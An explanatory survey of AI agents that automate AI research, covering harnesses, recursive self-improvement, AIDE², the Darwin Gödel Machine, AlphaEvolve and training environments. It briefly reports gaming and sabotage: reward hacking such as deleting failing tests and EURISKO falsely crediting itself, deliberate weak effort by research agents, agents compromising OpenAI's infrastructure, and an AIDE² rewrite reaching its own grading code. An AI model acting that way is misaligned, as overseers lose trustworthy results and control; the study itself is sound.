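# AI systems that automate AI research and engineering, and the alignment risks

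## What it means for AI to do AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that improves AI systems. The term covers everything from a chatbot that suggests a few lines of code to a group of agents that takes a project from hypothesis to written result. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly defines it as any use of AI that accelerates the science and engineering of making AI systems more capable. Some observers see the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with a sharp acceleration in capabilities and a loss of human understanding and control. Others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. CSET held an expert workshop on the question in July 2025 and reported no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau.

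AI systems that do AI research are usually research agents, which are language models equipped with tools and surrounding code to plan, write, run and revise experiments. A language model alone only produces text. The surrounding code, or harness, passes that text to a terminal or computing cluster and returns the output to the model. It also controls how the agent searches, what it remembers, which tools it may use and which checks its work must pass. Researchers often describe what an agent can do by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the agent completes half the time. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude could handle software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and of twelve hours two years later.

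### How developers make a model

Work on a new model starts with ideas for improving it, such as a change to the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers and connections), a different learning algorithm (the rule that adjusts the network's numerical weights) or a new source of data. Agents can now propose such ideas and design the experiments to test them. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and skilled humans in choosing goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of its coding agents into six phases (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating), and high-level planning accounts for a minimal share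 of what the agents write.

The next step is turning an idea into code, where agents have probably advanced furthest. Anthropic's engineers can give Claude a goal and let it choose the method. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged. Engineers direct and review the work, and an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged.

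Developers also assemble data. They collect very large amounts of text, images and programs, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind of data to include. Agents can write the filters and generate new training examples. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey for general readers, describes a sequence in which AI systems have learned to modify first their outputs and memory, then their weights, then the feedback they learn from, then their harnesses, and finally their training material and training tasks. At every stage, people outside the system have set its goals and kept control of the tests.

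In pre-training, the next stage, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. This value is large when the model is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right. Large runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and failures are expensive. Agents can monitor training jobs and repair them. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate while the crashes were still happening, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the problem to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally take two to three days. Agents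 also make training code faster, a task for which people can set the goal and the correctness checks in advance.

Reinforcement learning turns this general predictor into a system that completes tasks. Developers put the model in a training environment, which is a task with a starting state, permitted actions and a score. A coding environment might start with a faulty program, let the model edit files and run commands, and award a point if a set of tests passes. The model makes many attempts, and the learning algorithm adjusts its weights to make the kinds of action that earned high scores more likely. Some environments contain a simulator, a program that imitates part of the world. An agent can write the whole environment, including any simulator and the tests that assign the score. People decide which abilities the environments should teach, and they need to check that the score measures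 those abilities. Otherwise the model may learn reward hacking, which is raising the score without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. In the coding example, the model might delete the tests that fail.

Developers then evaluate the result for ability and for misalignment, which means a system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. They put most weight on a held-out score, which comes from data or tasks the agent could not see while it worked. This is because an agent that has tried hundreds of variants against one test will probably have found some that suit only that test. Agents can write and run evaluations, summarise the results and grade them. For example, when Anthropic measures how often Claude's coding sessions succeed, a separate instance of Claude judges the sessions. Anthropic still counts knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends as human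 strengths.

Most experiments use small models, since a full-size run costs too much to repeat. Someone then has to decide whether a change that helped on a small model belongs in the main training run, and how much computing power that run should get. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An algorithm that reaches the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute without new chips, which is one reason automated research could matter even when chips are scarce. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. They used that authority in July 2026, when the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

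This work increasingly produces a successor model, a later model that owes part of its code, data, training tasks or grading to an earlier one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. This gives the earlier model some influence over the later one. Most of the faults passed on this way would presumably be ordinary mistakes. A more serious possibility is sabotage, in which a research agent deliberately harms the work that people gave it, including by making a weak effort on purpose.

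### Assistance, whole projects and recursive loops

Recursive self-improvement, in its plain sense, is a loop in which an improved AI system helps to make the next improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and creates a better one, which then does the same, and so on. ABC News reported that some companies use the term whenever any feedback from AI contributes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. Anthropic uses the stricter definition, as does the testing company Vals AI, whose *Vals RSI Index* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as the development of successors without human involvement. People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

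Most commonly, an AI agent assists a researcher, who is responsible for the question and steps in as the work proceeds. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI studied over six months of 2026 involved at least one human intervention. An agent can also run a project, in which case it takes a goal, chooses the steps and returns with a finding. Anthropic described something close to this in September 2026, when it announced that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task end to end from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

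Neither of these creates a loop that improves its own ability to improve. An agent could run thousands of useful projects and be no better at research afterwards. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, defines terms that also work well for software. A capability gain means the system performs its tasks better. An inherited process revision means the next round of learning uses a changed procedure, such as a rewritten training program. An improver gain means the changed procedure is better at producing improvements than the old one.

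The test for an improver gain is a controlled comparison. Let Q(A, M, C) stand for the quality of the model that an improver A produces when it starts from model M with resources C. Suppose that improver A₁ has revised itself into A₂. The revision is an improver gain if

Q(A₂, M, C) > Q(A₁, M, C),

with the same starting model, the same resources and a measure of quality that neither improver can influence. Recursion in the strong sense needs this to hold repeatedly, with A₂ producing a still better A₃. Without the shared starting point, a rising score could come from extra computing power, more human help or an easier benchmark.

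Very few results meet this standard. AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent, ran unattended for eight days and kept seven successive improved versions, with gains on tasks it had not seen. This is a real closed loop, but as Huxiu noted in September 2026, nobody had shown that the later versions were better at improving another version. The same caution applies to the RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The index covers work such as debugging research systems, tuning training recipes and running machine-learning experiments. Despite its name, it measures the ability to take part in AI research, on which GPT-5.6 scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5.

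According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), recursive improvement can run through a whole research organisation of agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, not just one program that edits itself, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. On this view, a claim of autonomy means little unless the person making it says how much people are involved and where.

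### Five levels of self-improvement

Thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a finer scale in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which first appeared on 10 September 2026. The scale ranks systems by which decisions about improvement have passed from people to the AI. The levels below follow the summary in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The illustrations are hypothetical.

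| Level | What the AI system does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | An agent implements a training change from a researcher's specification |
| 2 | Diagnoses its weak spots and decides how to fix them | An agent notices poor results on long calculations and chooses a remedy |
| 3 | Decides what the model learns next | An agent picks or writes the next set of training tasks |
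| 4 | Decides how the model adapts after deployment | A system in use selects which experience to learn from |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself | An agent replaces the method by which it finds and selects changes |

The group sorted 491 existing papers on this ladder and put 75.4% of them at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. The Level 5 papers address redesigning the improvement process, but the group treats sustained gains across successive generations of models as an open problem. It regards coding as the clearest route up the ladder because tests give immediate feedback on changes to software, whereas feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slow and costly.

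Other researchers have begun to use the scale to limit their own claims. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of reusable skills for robots, places its loop at the first three levels and states that it does not reach the fifth. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto a release, so a Level 5 system could fall short of recursive self-improvement as Anthropic and Vals AI define it. The scale also does not measure speed, cost or scale of research, which companies try to capture in their safety frameworks' thresholds for automated research.

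### From Good's conjecture to company targets

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Scientific American has illustrated the idea with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, which played itself millions of times and overtook all its predecessors within days. The analogy is limited because AlphaGo Zero became better at Go without changing the learning algorithm that produced the improvement.

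Attempts to build such systems go back at least to EURISKO, a 1981 program that revised its own rules of thumb. It found that a rule could gain standing by falsely adding itself to the list of discoverers, an early case of reward hacking. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalised self-improvement in the Gödel machine, a hypothetical machine that starts with axioms describing its hardware, its environment, its own code and the utility it is trying to maximise. One part of its program acts while another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites part of its code, which may include the proof searcher, only once it has proved that making the change now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. This guarantee is strong if the axioms hold, but no one knows how to prove in advance that a given change to a large neural network will help. More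 recent systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, test changes by experiment instead of proof.

Jeff Clune, a machine-learning researcher, made a more practical proposal in 2019. He observed that learned components in machine learning tend to eventually replace hand-designed ones, and argued that the field should apply this lesson to its own work. His proposed "AI-generating algorithm" would search for architectures, search for learning algorithms, and generate the training environments in which the resulting systems learn. The proposal predates capable language models, and Clune had in mind large-scale search and evolution more than agents that read papers and write code, but these three tasks correspond closely to jobs that research agents now perform.

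Companies have since set target dates for automating AI research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company expected to have an automated research intern by September 2026, according to The Information. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, gave March 2028 as the date for systems capable of more advanced research. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher, which OpenAI wants to work under human supervision.

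*What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. A company that had such a system could still choose to keep people involved. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that people at his company xAI, which develops the Grok models, were "gradually getting less and less in the loop". OpenAI has written that the benefits of automated research do not make rapid recursive self-improvement an outcome it should necessarily pursue, and that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

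## How a research agent designs better AI systems

A research agent improves an AI system mostly by trial and error. It proposes a code change, runs the result, reads the score, keeps or discards the change, and picks what to edit next. The language model proposes the changes, and the harness runs and scores them. Because each decision is based on a score, the loop can run for days without a person.

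Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published about the simplest working example, *autoresearch*, in March 2026. The project has three files that matter. The agent edits one file, which holds a small language model, its learning algorithm and its training loop. A second file prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The third contains instructions that a person writes in plain English. Every experiment trains the model for five minutes on a single chip, so an agent can run about a hundred overnight. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on, and lower is better. Counting per byte keeps scores comparable even if the agent changes the model's vocabulary.

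In Karpathy's own trial, an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training, according to Kahn's Fortune article *The Karpathy Loop* (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This second test helped rule out changes that had seemed to work only by chance. The agent was tuning a much smaller model than the one that powered it, so its changes did not improve the agent itself.

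Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that AI companies have used for years to tune models automatically. The loop is much the same, but the proposals come from a different source. AutoML methods usually choose from settings and architectures that experts define in advance, and many pick changes at random or by simple evolution. A language model can write any code and draw on considerable prior knowledge of what has worked before. Karpathy called the older architecture search "totally useless by comparison". That prior knowledge may also explain why the improvements are often unoriginal. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a similar loop that improved all three of its starting training recipes by applying known techniques, with no human intervention during the search.

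### AIDE and its tree of programs

Autoresearch keeps one current version of the code and accepts or rejects changes to it. Such a search can get stuck, since it has no built-in way to return to an approach that it dropped early. AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration), an agent that the company Weco AI released in April 2024, keeps every attempt in a tree. Each node is a complete program, and each link joins a program to the one it came from. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine-learning engineering as a search for the program s with the highest value of h(s), where h is an evaluator that runs a program and returns a number. The loop has five steps:

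1. The search policy, a fixed rule in the harness, picks a program from the tree to work on.
2. The harness summarises the earlier attempts, including their scores and any useful error messages.
3. The language model writes a new program, using the chosen program and the summary.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The harness adds the program and its score to the tree, then goes back to the first step. When the budget runs out, it returns the program with the highest score.

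The model can write a new program in three ways. To draft, it outlines a plan and writes a program from scratch. To debug, it uses a broken program's error log to try to repair the program without changing the approach. To improve, it makes exactly one change to a working program, such as a different optimiser, so that any difference in the score comes from that change. Under the search policy, the model writes drafts until it has enough of them, then debugs broken programs up to a set number of attempts, and otherwise improves the best program so far.

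Suppose the task is to predict house prices. AIDE might draft three programs, one of which crashes because of a typing error while the others score 0.71 and 0.74. It fixes the error, the repaired program scores 0.78, and AIDE works on improving that program from then on. If it had kept only the best working program after each step, it would have discarded the program that crashed and missed the best approach.

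On 16 competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, this early version of AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat 51% of human entrants on average, compared with 35% for a leading AutoML product and 41% for a person using ChatGPT. OpenAI later tested AIDE on MLE-Bench, a larger set of Kaggle competitions. With GPT-4o, it won a medal in 8.7% of them, about twice the rate of the next-best harness running the same model. Switching to the stronger o1-preview roughly doubled the rate again, to 16.9%. In this case a better harness helped about as much as a better model, which makes the harness a natural thing for an agent to work on.

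### AIDE²: a loop around the loop

AIDE is itself a program, so another agent can edit it in the same way. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built on this idea. In its inner loop, a research agent works on a set of tasks, and the outer loop rewrites that agent's harness.

In the inner loop, an agent a starts from existing code x₀ for a task t and proposes one candidate after another:

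xᵢ = a(x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁; pubₜ(x₀), …, pubₜ(xᵢ₋₁))

Each candidate depends on all the earlier ones and on their public scores, pubₜ, which are the only scores the agent can read. The agent works until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which covers both the language model and the cost of running the candidates. It then hands in one solution, yₜ. The outer loop grades the agent by the average private score of its solutions over all T tasks:

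g(a) = (1/T) Σₜ privₜ(yₜ)

The private scores come from data that the inner agent never sees. The outer loop then repeats the inner loop's procedure one level up. An outer agent B reads the earlier agents and their grades and proposes the next rewrite:

aₖ = B(a₀, …, aₖ₋₁; g(a₀), …, g(aₖ₋₁))

The agent with the best grade so far becomes the incumbent, and B edits it in the next round.

The loop selects agents on the private score, which is held out from the inner agent, because selecting on public scores would favour agents whose solutions fit only the visible data. This choice mattered in practice, since about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected across three runs had beaten the incumbent on the public score. The budget is also fixed, so a new agent cannot improve its grade by spending more.

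The separation is incomplete, however, because the outer agent reads the private grades and uses them to propose new rewrites. The loop also keeps the rewrite with the highest of many noisy grades, so a rewrite can win partly by luck, and the winner's grade probably overstates its quality. Weco therefore uses the private grade to select rewrites and outside benchmarks to show that the gains are general.

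### The eight-day run

The main run began with a stripped-down version of AIDE. The outer agent was the production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. Their tasks involved training machine-learning models, devising algorithms for contest-style optimisation problems, or improving the harnesses of other AI systems.

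Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, the first at step 2 and the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's human-built production agent on the same tasks. This was the main run, and two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

Most of the changes address problems familiar to people who build agents. The original agent always worked on its best program, so nearly all of its attempts could descend from one early draft. The final version sorts its drafts under five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and divides its effort among them with a bandit algorithm, which balances options that have worked well against options it has tried less often. Every five steps, it also continues the best program so far under a different strategy. The other large change is to the agent's memory.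 The original agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into its prompts, which grew steadily longer. The final agent uses a short summary instead, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget buys more attempts.

Weco then tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the run. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation problems from programming contests, and its score is similar to a contest rating. The MLE-Bench score is the average percentile among human entrants. In FML-Bench, agents try to improve realistic machine-learning research code. In the WeatherBench 2 task, agents improve the core of a physics-based weather model, and the score is the gain in forecasting skill. The ± figures are one standard error.

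| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Agent from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

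The final agent clearly outperforms the starting agent on all four benchmarks. It is also well ahead of the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, though there the human-built agent did no better than the starting one. The two are level on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about the size of the error. The weather result is striking because nothing in the run resembled weather forecasting. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods on every attempt, while the other two agents found something comparable at most once in three. However, this was only one task with three attempts per agent. Overall, eight days of automated search produced an agent at least as good as the product of two years of human work. But the search built on human work too, since the first agent already had AIDE's tree search and the outer agent was the human-built agent itself.

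The gains also carried over to other language models. With a budget of $20 per run on ALE-Bench, the final harness with Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858, slightly above the starting harness's 1796 with the far stronger Claude Fable 5. The starting harness did worse at this budget partly because 48 of its runs ended early when the prompt exceeded the model's context window. On MLE-Bench the benefit was smaller, and with Fable 5 it was within the margin of error. A better harness may help a stronger model less on that kind of task.

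### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

AIDE² changed only harnesses. The outer agent and the language models, which supply most of the agents' ability, stayed the same. Each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the outer agent's next edit but never replaced the outer agent, so the seven rewrites are gains in capability. Showing whether they are also better at improving agents would take a separate test.

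Srikanth and colleagues ran such a test, called the ignition test. They started six new runs of 50 steps each from the step-47 agent. The outer agent was the step-47 agent in three runs and the human-built agent in the other three. This is close to the controlled comparison needed to show an improver gain. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent as the outer agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The runs with the step-47 agent approached their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but three runs each are too few to tell whether that was chance. Weco called the result inconclusive and said that a decisive test would cost too much.

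Noise is a problem in the main loop too. The inner agent's search goes differently each time and the scoring of its solutions varies, so a bad rewrite can occasionally score well and become the basis for all later ones. The resulting agents are also hard to understand. One rule in the final agent penalises suspiciously high scores, but when Weco replayed it over the test runs, it had never changed which solution the agent picked. Nobody has worked out which of the other additions improve its performance.

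A smaller experiment suggests that changing the search method can improve results. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) adds an outer loop to Karpathy's, in which a language model writes new search mechanisms and inserts them while the inner loop is running. With these mechanisms, the search lowered the validation error by 0.045, against 0.009 for the inner loop alone. The larger figure has an uncertainty of ±0.030, so the paper's headline claim of "five times better" is a rough estimate. The successful mechanisms included a bandit algorithm, like the one in AIDE²'s final agent, and they worked by pushing the model towards options it would otherwise have avoided. Language models apparently tend to settle on one approach too soon, and the separate outer loops in these two systems found similar remedies.

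### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system in which coding agents revise their own code. The system starts with a simple agent that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In every round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system tests this child on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well. Any child that still works and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

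By design, the search keeps weaker agents instead of editing only the current best. An agent's chance of being selected as a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A search that discarded every agent that scored below its parent would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

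After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A separate run raised it from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The useful changes included finer editing tools and a routine that attempts a task several times and has a model pick the best attempt. They helped across benchmarks, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. They also helped across models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent.

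Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing. That version improved at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is better evidence of an improver gain than the AIDE² ignition test, because both versions began with the same agent and differed in whether the editor could improve. The comparison still rests on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding problems is also better at redesigning itself. This is reasonable because both are coding tasks, but redesigning an agent also takes judgement about which features are worth adding, which SWE-bench does not test. The method is also slow, as a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

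The agent could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Later systems have changed this part of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own score, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. Hyperagents, another 2026 system, also lets the system edit its procedure for proposing modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Each such change gives the system more room to improve and leaves less of the process for people to design. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose researchers helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports having seen some self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in deployment.

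### Algorithms, training objectives and papers

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that applies the loop to algorithms. The system keeps a database of programs and puts promising ones into prompts. Two Gemini models write variations, a fast one for breadth and a stronger one for depth, and automated evaluators run and score them. The system then adds the best variations to the database. To stop the programs from all converging on one idea, it can keep several separate populations or preserve the best program of each type.

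Google runs some of the resulting code in its infrastructure. A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The system also sped up one of the core calculations in Gemini's architecture by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1% because that calculation is a small part of training, presumably about a twentieth. AlphaEvolve also removed unneeded parts from an arithmetic circuit, and the new design went into an upcoming version of Google's AI chips after checks confirmed that it still computed the right answers. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for optimising chip designs and had found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Since Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, these savings feed back into the next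 Gemini, but this feedback loop runs through a whole company and each measured gain is small.

DiscoPOP came from a search for a better training objective. After pre-training, developers often train a model on pairs of answers, one of which a human rater preferred. A loss function determines how hard the training pushes on each pair. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability that it gave before this stage. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the quantity

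ρ = log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − log[π(l)/π₀(l)]

measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer. A standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the loss log(1 + exp(−βρ)), which shrinks as ρ grows, with β setting the scale. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write alternatives as computer code. For each one they trained the same model on the same data with the same settings, scored it on a conversation test called MT-Bench, and gave the score back to GPT-4 before it made its next proposal. They tried about 100. The one they named DiscoPOP is

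(1 − s) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s · exp(−βρ),

where s lies between 0 and 1 and rises with ρ. It therefore shifts from the standard loss to an exponential one as the model comes to favour the preferred answer.

The search also shows why held-out tests matter. The loss with the best MT-Bench score, 7.98 compared with 7.89 for DPO, did worse than DPO on a second test, where its model won 72% of comparisons with the starting model and DPO's won 79%. DiscoPOP ranked only sixth on MT-Bench among the seven discovered losses listed, but it did well on the second test. It won 13.2% of comparisons against GPT-4 and DPO won 11.2%, a modest difference given an error of about one point on each figure. People used these results to make the final choice, so the second test was no longer fully held out. GPT-4 also both proposed the losses and graded the two tests.

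The AI Scientist does the most varied work, since it produces a complete research paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains how it generates ideas, discards any that resemble published work, runs experiments, writes the paper, and reviews it. In its more open-ended version, the experiments form a tree much like AIDE's, with stages for a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of which components matter. A language model chooses the most promising experiment to carry into the next stage.

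A paper has no obvious numerical score, so the team built an automated reviewer. On papers from 2025, it predicted conference decisions about as well as human reviewers had predicted one another's in an earlier experiment, with a balanced accuracy of 66% in both cases. But it was more lenient, accepting 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. This leniency makes it a weak target for a system that might learn to write whatever the reviewer accepts.

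The team therefore also submitted three papers to human reviewers at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. One scored 6.33 out of 10, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Nobody edited the papers, but people chose the most promising outputs at each stage. The system used models from 2025, and its papers had improved steadily with each model generation, so newer models would presumably do better.

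### Who sets the score

These systems differ most in what they let the agent change. In all of them, people chose what would count as an improvement.

| System | What the agent can change | What stays fixed | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | A small model and its training code | Data, time limit and scoring code | Error on unseen text, a measure Karpathy chose |
| AIDE² | The harness of a research agent | Language models, outer agent, tasks and budgets | Private data for tasks that Weco chose |
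| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own harness | Language models, archive and selection rules | Public coding benchmarks |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, low-level code and circuit designs | Language models and evaluator during a run | An evaluator that the user usually supplies |
| DiscoPOP search | The loss function | Starting model, data and training settings | A conversation test that GPT-4 grades |
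| The AI Scientist | Ideas, experiments and the written paper | Language models and order of the phases | Model-based judges, then human reviewers |

Choosing the score can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had failed to specify only when they saw the first results. Once a good score exists, the rest of the work can go quickly. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent started from an almost empty program for aligning text with recordings of Quran recitation. On held-out data, the agent's best program did about ten times better than a pipeline that people had refined for months, and it replaced that pipeline in the live application.

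The division between what an agent can change and what stays fixed can also be less strict than a table suggests. One of the scoring scripts in AIDE² had a bug that made it crash on every test case if a single case failed. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible, but it means a rewrite of the agent had reached the code that graded it.

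## How agents build simulators and training tasks

Research agents also write the simulated environments in which other AI systems train. A system trained by trial and error learns from the consequences of its own actions, which a fixed set of recordings cannot supply. Footage of careful drivers, for instance, does not show what happens when a car brakes too late. Real-world trials can show this, but robots break, customers object to thousands of practice orders, and conditions do not return to the same starting point for another attempt. Developers therefore do much of this training in software, where they can run many copies of an environment at once and reset each one instantly.

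Writing that software is research engineering because the environment determines what the system can learn, and developers can easily mistake a fault in the environment for a failure of the system. It is also expensive when people do it. In early 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI companies and environment-building start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several said one training task costs $200 to $2,000, and one said a faithful copy of a workplace program such as Slack costs around $300,000. By one estimate, training on a task uses about $2,400 of computing power, so a bad task can waste more money on computing than it cost to build.

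### The parts of a training environment

At each step k, the simulated world is in some state sₖ. The system observes part of that state and chooses an action aₖ from a permitted set, and a rule of change T produces the next state:

sₖ₊₁ = T(sₖ, aₖ)

A reward function scores what happens, and training adjusts the policy, the system's rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected total reward. Whoever writes the environment must also decide where each attempt begins, when it ends and which tasks come first. The table gives two hypothetical cases.

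| Part | Simulated vehicle | Simulated online shop |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position, speed and location of obstacles | Database of products, customers and orders |
| Rules of change | Braking lowers the speed at a rate set by friction | A completed order reduces the stock |
| Permitted actions | Accelerate, coast, brake | Search, add to basket, pay |
| Reward | Progress, minus a penalty for collisions | 1 if the database ends up with the right order |
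| Starting conditions | Initial speed and distance to the obstacle | Customer's account and current stock |
| Order of difficulty | Slow approaches before fast ones | Single purchases before exchanges |

The order of difficulty matters because of how training uses the scores. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Attempt i then receives the advantage

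Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ,

where Rᵢ is its reward, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing. Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one suggested retiring a task once the rate reaches about 70%.

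### From reward functions to whole environments

Researchers first had language models design only one part of a training task, the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their rewards suboptimal. Rewards are hard to design because an agent often learns poorly when it is rewarded only for reaching the true goal. A robot hand learning to turn a cup will fail almost every early attempt, so it needs a reward that gives credit for partial progress.

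Eureka automates the trial and error of writing reward functions. People supply the simulator and a fitness score that measures the true goal. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions as code. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy with each one. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function, its fitness score and a record of how the value of each term changed during training, and uses them to write 16 more. A run has five rounds. In one example, GPT-4 first rewarded a hand for bringing an object close to a target orientation and keeping its fingertips near the object. It later sharpened the first term, capped the second and added a third for the object's speed of rotation.

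Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered 10 kinds of simulated robot. Both sides used training settings that people had tuned to suit the human rewards, which made the comparison harder for Eureka. But the experiments were all in simulation, where a policy can often score well by straining the robot's motors or moving unnaturally.

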